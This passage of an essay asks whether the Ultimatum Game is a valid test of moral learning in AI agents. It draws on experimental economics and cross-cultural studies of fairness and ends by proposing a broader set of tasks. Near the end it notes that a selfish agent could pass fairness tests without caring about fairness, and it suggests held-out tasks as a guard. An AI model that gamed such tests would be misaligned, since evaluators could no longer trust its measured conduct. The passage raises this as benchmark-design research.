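Here R is the ordinary reward, L is the average squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the template's, and λ sets how much the template matters. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which a single agent in a role-playing game chose the honest action more often as λ increased.

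Finally, researchers would test whether the agent keeps its habits when they swap its partners or reverse its incentives. Tennant and colleagues' Defective Coordination game is close to a test of reversed incentives. It also shows a problem with templates, because one that favoured the action labelled "cooperate" would leave both players with 1 point each when they could have had 4. To be useful across games, a template has to represent how an action affects others, and specifying that in an unfamiliar game is most of the original problem.

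*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* proposes a combined approach but doesn't test it. It also asks whether any such agent can avoid turning its separate goals back into a single number when it acts. Even if none can, separate rewards will make failures in a new game easier to diagnose, as the separate tables do in Zhang and colleagues' model.

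## Is the Ultimatum Game a valid stand-in for moral learning?

Most of the agents described so far learned in one kind of game, and what they learned carries over only partly to others. Treating the Ultimatum Game as a model of moral learning depends on an argument with three premises:

1. People's play in the game reflects fairness.
2. An agent that reproduces this play has learned something of what lies behind it.
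3. Fairness in this game is informative about morality more widely.

Any of these assumptions could be false even if the others are true. People might offer half only because they fear that a lower offer would be refused. An agent might learn to offer half through a process unrelated to people's reasons for doing so. And someone who divides £10 evenly with a stranger might still break promises or ignore a person in need.

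### Does human play reflect fairness?

Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, tested whether fairness alone could explain proposers' offers. They compared the Ultimatum Game with the Dictator Game, where the other player can't refuse. Proposers who only wanted to be fair would offer the same in both, but the most common offer was half in the Ultimatum Game and nothing in the Dictator Game. Self-interest alone doesn't explain the results either, because a cluster of dictators still gave half, as Cooper and Kagel (2009) note in *Other Regarding Preferences*, a survey of such experiments.

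Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, found a similar pattern in London, where people from a single group of participants divided £10 in both games:

| | Dictator Game | Ultimatum Game |
|---|---|---|
| Offered nothing | 37% | 3% |
| Offered half | 25% | 37% |

According to *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005), students offer 40% to 45% of the money on average in the Ultimatum Game and usually 20% to 30% in the Dictator Game, where the recipient can't refuse. So students still give a little over half of a typical Ultimatum Game offer when there is no risk of refusal, and the rest is presumably strategic.

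The small sums in these experiments don't seem to explain the generosity. In a Slovak experiment that Cooper and Kagel describe, the sum ranged from a modest amount to three months' wages. As the sum rose, the average offer fell only from 45% to 43% of it, while the refusal rate for offers below half fell from 26% to 14%.

#### Small changes to the Dictator Game

The giving that remains in the Dictator Game doesn't necessarily come from a concern for fairness. The economists John List and Nicholas Bardsley let dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it. Dictators became less generous, and some took money. If they had been aiming for a fair division, adding an option less fair than all the others shouldn't have changed what they gave. Some may have been choosing something that looked decent compared with the worst option.

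Dictators also care about how they look to others. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues hid who had given what even from the experimenter, more dictators kept everything. In an experiment by James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim, a chance event sometimes overruled the dictator and left the recipient with nothing. As this became more likely, more dictators chose to give nothing, perhaps because observers could then blame chance. In another experiment, dictators who knew the recipient's surname gave 27.2% on average, compared with 18.3% when both players were anonymous.

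#### Who chose the offer, and what else they could have chosen

Whether responders refuse an offer depends on more than its size. Fehr and Schmidt noted that people accept lower offers from a random device than from a proposer. In an experiment by Sally Blount that Cooper and Kagel describe, some offers came from a third person with no stake in the result. The lowest offers people would accept from this person were about the same as from a proposer. Responders seem to have objected to a person choosing an unequal split, whether or not that person stood to gain from it.

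In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) let proposers keep 8 and offer 2 in every game, but varied the alternative. The only alternative was an even split in one game, keeping 2 and offering 8 in another, and keeping everything in a third. In a control game, the proposer had no choice. Cooper and Kagel report that responders refused the offer of 2 most often when the proposer could have split evenly. Proposers seem to have expected this. Only 31% chose to keep 8 when they could have split evenly, compared with 73% when the alternative was to keep 2 and 100% when it was to keep everything.

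Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't explain this difference. Accepting the offer is worth 2 − 6α to the responder whatever else the proposer could have done, so the same people should refuse it in all four games. With the weights Fehr and Schmidt assumed, 70% of responders would refuse, but only 18% did when the proposer had no choice. Even 18% may be too high. Cooper and Kagel compare it with another experiment, in which all 36 participants preferred 200 for themselves and 800 for somebody else to nothing for both. They attribute the different results to how the researchers asked the question.

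Responders' decisions also depend on what other people are offered. In *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) told responders the average offer before they decided, and both offers and refusals increased. Bohnet and Zeckhauser think people dislike departures from a norm of equity, which is different from disliking a gap in income.

A refusal can also be a way to express anger. In an experiment by Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser, responders refused 60% of offers of a fifth of the money or less. When they could also send the proposer a written message, they refused only 32%, and about 80% of these low offers drew an angry or otherwise negative message. A learning agent that can only accept or refuse can't reveal this kind of substitution of messages for refusals.

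#### Different societies

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students in industrialised countries. In their 2005 study, Henrich and colleagues took the Ultimatum Game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, for stakes of at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from 25% among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57% in Lamalera, a fishing and trading village in Indonesia. The results for six of the other societies were as follows:

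| Society | Average offer | Offers refused | Offers of 20% or less refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |

In the learning models, refusals push offers up, but these societies don't show that pattern. The Tsimane refused no offers and still offered more on average than the Hadza, who refused almost a quarter of offers. Each person played only once, so proposers couldn't learn from refusals during the experiment. The Au and Gnau refused offers above half nearly as often as offers below half, which neither envy nor self-interest explains well. They may have refused large offers because accepting a large gift can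 create an obligation to reciprocate.

Henrich and colleagues also estimated the most profitable offer in each society where responders had refused at least one offer. The average offer was higher in every case. This suggests that fear of refusal isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't prove that proposers wanted to be fair, because those who disliked risk might have offered extra for safety.

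A second round of experiments, with 2,148 people in 15 populations, included the Dictator Game. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010) reports average offers of 26% to 47% in the Dictator Game and 25% to 51% in the Ultimatum Game. These ranges are close, so the large gap between students' offers in the two games may not be typical of people in general.

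Offers were higher where households bought more of their food in markets, and this measure alone accounted for 52% of the differences between populations in average Dictator offers. Responders were more demanding in larger communities. By the study's estimates, the most common acceptance threshold is zero in a community of 50 people and half the sum in one of 5,000. These are correlations across a small number of populations, so they can't establish that markets make people fairer. But the link between markets and offers didn't weaken when the analysis took local thresholds into account, which suggests that fear of refusal or punishment isn't the only reason people in market societies gave more.

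Henrich and colleagues think cash and anonymity lead players to apply their society's norms for dealing with strangers. They warn against treating results from industrialised countries as direct evidence about human nature.

Human play in the Ultimatum Game reflects fairness, but also fear of refusal, concern for appearances and local custom. An agent trained to offer 40% reproduces the combined result of all four in one kind of society.

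### Has an agent that plays like a person learned what people have learned?

Haas anticipates part of this problem. She accepts that the Ultimatum Game only appears to track fairness and doesn't explain how fairness works. She replies that this is enough for a fairness gridworld, because its purpose is to compare an agent with a benchmark of human behaviour. She adds that building such agents might help researchers look inside the "black box" of fairness.

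The reply works as a defence of using the game to study people, since a measure can be useful without explaining what it measures. But a measure that works for one population can fail for another. Grip strength, for example, is a good indicator of general health in older people but not in robots. Even if generous offers usually accompany a concern for fairness in people, we can't assume that they do in an agent that learned to make such offers in a different way.

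The same even split can come from patient Q-learners with no fairness term, from selfish proposers whose partners refuse less, or from agents with a strong guilt weight. We can put a rough number on how little an even split then tells an observer. Payoff-only agents in Zhang and colleagues' model split evenly about 85% of the time, and agents with a strong fairness reward did so almost 100% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an agent has the fairness reward, after one even split, are

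$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1.00}{0.85} \approx 1.2 \times \text{old odds}$$

An observer who is 50% confident that an agent cares about more than its own payoff should become only about 54% confident after seeing it offer an even split. Watching the same agent for many more rounds won't help much, because a pair that has settled on an even split tends to stay there. The evidence would be much stronger if the responder couldn't refuse, both agents had had time to adapt, and a payoff-only agent offered half in only 5% of rounds. One even split would then multiply the odds by about 20, raising the observer's confidence from 50% to 95%.

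Comparing agents with people across several versions of the game is therefore more informative than comparing them on one:

| Change to the game | People | Agent rewarded only with its payoff | Agent with a strong guilt weight (β = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responder can't refuse | Offers fall, but many still give | Offers nothing once it has relearned | Still offers half |
| A proposer who offers 2 out of 10 could have offered 5 | Refuse more often | Has no reason to refuse more, unless this brings better offers later | Has no reason to refuse more |
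| An onlooker can fine a dictator | Usually offer less | Offers more if it expects to lose more from fines | Still offers half |

The last row comes from a 2010 study by Henrich and colleagues, in which a third player could give up some money to take three times as much from the dictator. Average offers usually fell when this player was added, and the researchers did not establish why. An agent that had learned only to avoid losses would instead offer more.

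Neither agent matches people in every row. A mixed population, with some agents above β = 0.5 and others below, could reproduce the fall in average offers when nobody can refuse, but not the effect of the alternatives, because the formula doesn't include them. An agent could learn to respond to alternatives if its observations included them and its reward favored responding to them.

The table also separates modeling human moral psychology from building a fair machine, two aims that studies of learning agents often treat as one. An agent that offers half to a powerless partner is arguably fairer than most people, but a designer who wanted it to match human play would have to train it to give less. Haas's benchmark is suitable for modeling people, but less so for building a fair machine.

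*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* recommends that benchmark builders first specify the ability they want to measure, what doesn't count as that ability, and how behaviour should change when the conditions change. For the Ultimatum Game, this would mean deciding beforehand whether a fair agent should offer less when its partner can't refuse, since a researcher who decides afterwards can count either result as a success.

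### Does play in the game predict conduct elsewhere?

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested whether people who are generous in economic games are also generous outside them. They recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students, for three sessions in one week. In the first, participants reported how often they had done 20 kinds of good deed, such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. In the second, they played seven games, including Dictator, Ultimatum and public goods games. They also played a trust game, in which one player sends money that triples on the way and the other decides how much to return.

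In the third session, participants did an unrelated task and received £30 in notes and coins. As each left, a research assistant asked for one of five things: help carrying two boxes, a phone to make a call, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory. Of those asked, 88% helped with the boxes and 70% lent their phone. Between a third and just under 60% gave money, depending on the cause.

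Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez then compared eight decisions from the games with behaviour in the five situations, plus a combined measure of donations. Only one of the 48 correlations was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance at the 5% level. The games predicted self-reported good deeds slightly better. Three of the eight decisions correlated significantly with the total score for these deeds, but none of the three correlations was above 0.2, and none involved the Ultimatum Game.

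This is weaker evidence against the Ultimatum Game than it seems. Each participant faced only one situation, and only half had been proposers, so about 25 people in the boxes situation had made an Ultimatum offer. With a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. There was also little variation in helping for the games to predict, because nearly everyone helped with the boxes.

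Single decisions are noisy as well. Someone might give nothing because they are late for a train, or offer £3 in one game and £5 in the next. Noise of this kind shrinks the correlation that researchers observe:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{game}} \times R_{\text{field}}}$$

R is a measure's reliability, the share of its variation that isn't noise. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.5 for the game and 0.3 for the request, the observed correlation is only about 0.19. Repeating each measurement and averaging its results would give a fairer test.

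The combined measure of donations is stronger evidence. It covers 180 people, so for the decisions that every participant made, a correlation of about 0.15 would have been significant, but no correlation was. If giving in these games and giving on the way out of the building have a common cause, it's probably a weak one.

Of the 26 earlier studies that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez sort by result, seven found a link between games and behaviour outside the laboratory, five found none and 14 found some links but not others. They suspect that journals favour positive results, so the link may be weaker than it appears. The published version of their paper, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, adds a systematic review and meta-analysis of this literature and also concludes that the games explain social behaviour in the field poorly.

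The games do seem to have something in common. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez count 48 correlations between game decisions in the London data, of which 32 were significant. Other researchers had the same people play four games and found that inequality aversion predicted a group's average behaviour but was less accurate for individuals.

This may explain why the anthropologists are more optimistic. Henrich and colleagues found in 2005 that the way people played often resembled their society's everyday dealings, but that individuals' age, sex or wealth didn't consistently explain it. So the Ultimatum Game could be a reasonable guide to a group's norms for dealing with strangers but a poor guide to one member's character. Similarly, an agent trained on a community's offers might learn something about the community's norms, but an even split from one agent is weak evidence of how it will treat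 people in other situations.

Researchers can test agents much more thoroughly than people, because an agent can play thousands of rounds and face any number of requests. They can therefore measure whether an agent's bargaining predicts its other behaviour instead of assuming that it does. So far, the transfer tests on language models give little support to the idea that testing an agent on one game is enough.

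### What the game leaves out

In the Ultimatum Game, two strangers divide money that neither has earned, and at worst both leave with nothing. This simplicity makes the game easy to analyse, but it also removes most of what people consider when deciding what is fair.

The Ultimatum Game leaves out need and desert, because the players know nothing about each other's circumstances and the money is a windfall. In the Dictator Game, people give substantially more when they know that the recipient needs the money. They give less when they have earned the sum through a test, and some give more than half when the recipient has earned it. An agent that has learned to offer half cannot take account of need or desert.

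The total is also fixed, so the game can't distinguish a dislike of inequality from other concerns about how people fare. Cooper and Kagel describe an experiment by Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel in which one person chose between three allocations for a group of three:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest person | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| Person who chooses | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Poorest person | 5 | 3 | 1 |
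| Share who chose it | 70% | 27% | 3% |

If envy is at least as strong as guilt, as Fehr and Schmidt assume, the chooser should prefer allocation C, which most reduces the gap with the richest person. Hardly anyone chose C, and most people preferred A, which has the largest total and gives the poorest person the most. In another version, 77% still chose A, even though it gave them 7 and C would have given them 9. An agent that offers half because its reward penalizes inequality could therefore behave quite differently from people when the total can vary.

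Third parties don't appear in the game either, and when researchers add one, people often ignore them. John Kagel and Katherine Wolfe had a proposer divide $15 among three people. A random draw then decided which of the other two could accept or refuse. If that person refused, both they and the proposer got nothing, while the bystander received a fixed sum. Responders refused 21% of offers when the bystander would get nothing and 20% when the bystander would get $12. The results were similar when a refusal cost the bystander $10. These responders were willing to punish an unfair proposer even at an innocent person's expense, which is a poor moral ideal for an agent to learn.

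The standard game involves almost no harm, since a low offer only means that the responder gains less. It also involves no promises, because the players can't talk, though people do react to broken promises. In an experiment by Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness, players could lie about their intention to make a fair choice, and the other player punished 9 of 16 such lies (56%). When players had to state in advance how they would respond to every possible action, they punished only 28%, so this reaction also depends on how researchers ask for the response.

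Finally, the players usually share an obvious standard, the even split. Lyzhov, Treutlein and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, point out that research on agents with both common and conflicting interests typically uses environments with a single cooperative outcome. Real disputes often involve several. Suppose that two people have earned 100 together, and the one who did 70% of the work offers the other 30, in proportion to the work. The other believes in equal shares and refuses anything below 40. They end up with nothing, even though both are trying to be fair, and training each of them further in their own standard would only make them less willing to compromise.

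The *Nature* paper on moral competence, by Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and others, treats this plurality of moral views as a central problem for AI systems that people use worldwide. UAB Reporter gives the example of organ transplants, where an AI system would have to prove its moral competence before deciding who receives an organ. A kidney can't be divided between patients, so the system would have to weigh need, expected benefit and time already spent waiting, and people disagree about how much each of these factors should count.

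### A better set of tasks

The Ultimatum Game could still be one task among several. Each of the tasks below changes something that the standard game holds fixed, and each counts against a different explanation of an agent's even splits:

| Task | What to look for | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mix Ultimatum and Dictator rounds, and tell the agent which is which | It gives a fair share in both | It fears refusal |
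| Let a dictator take money as well as give it | The new option doesn't change what it gives | It avoids the worst option on any list |
| Show a responder the same low offer with different alternatives | It refuses more often when the proposer rejected a fairer option | It has a fixed acceptance threshold |
| Make one player needier than the other | The needier player gets more, even when that isn't the agent | It has a habit of offering half |
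| Let one player earn most of the sum | The earner gets more, even when that isn't the agent | It wants equal payoffs however they came about |
| Offer a choice between a smaller gap and a better result for the poorest | It helps the poorest | It only dislikes being ahead or behind |
| Add a bystander who can't refuse or retaliate | It doesn't harm the bystander to gain or to punish | It considers only the partner it is bargaining with |
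| Let the agent make a promise that later becomes costly | It keeps the promise | It cares only about the final split |
| Pair it with a partner who has another reasonable standard | It looks for a compromise | It applies one rule to everybody |

A task that tests whether an agent values promises has to distinguish this from a dislike of inequality. Suppose an agent promises its partner 5 out of 10, and the partner then receives 10 from somewhere else. An agent that only dislikes inequality will keep all 10, because both players then have the same amount. One that values promises will still give the 5. If the partner had received nothing from elsewhere, both agents would have given 5, and the task would not have distinguished them. Nobody should be able to punish the agent for breaking its promise either, or a selfish agent might keep its promise too.

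A selfish agent trained on all nine tasks with a reward for each correct response could pass them without any concern for fairness. Some tasks should therefore stay out of training, and the rest should vary in wording, labels and amounts. As Mao and colleagues recommend, the tasks should also vary how much an agent gives up to act fairly and how much it gives up to do something morally neutral, so that it can't pass just by being inflexible.

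Having people do the same tasks would show which responses are common, but not which are right. An agent that ignored the bystander would resemble the responders in Kagel and Wolfe's experiment, but it should still fail the test. Researchers would therefore have to state and defend a standard for each task. Where reasonable people disagree, as they do about how much need and desert should count, researchers would have to accept more than one answer and check that the agent applies its standard as strictly to itself as to its partner.
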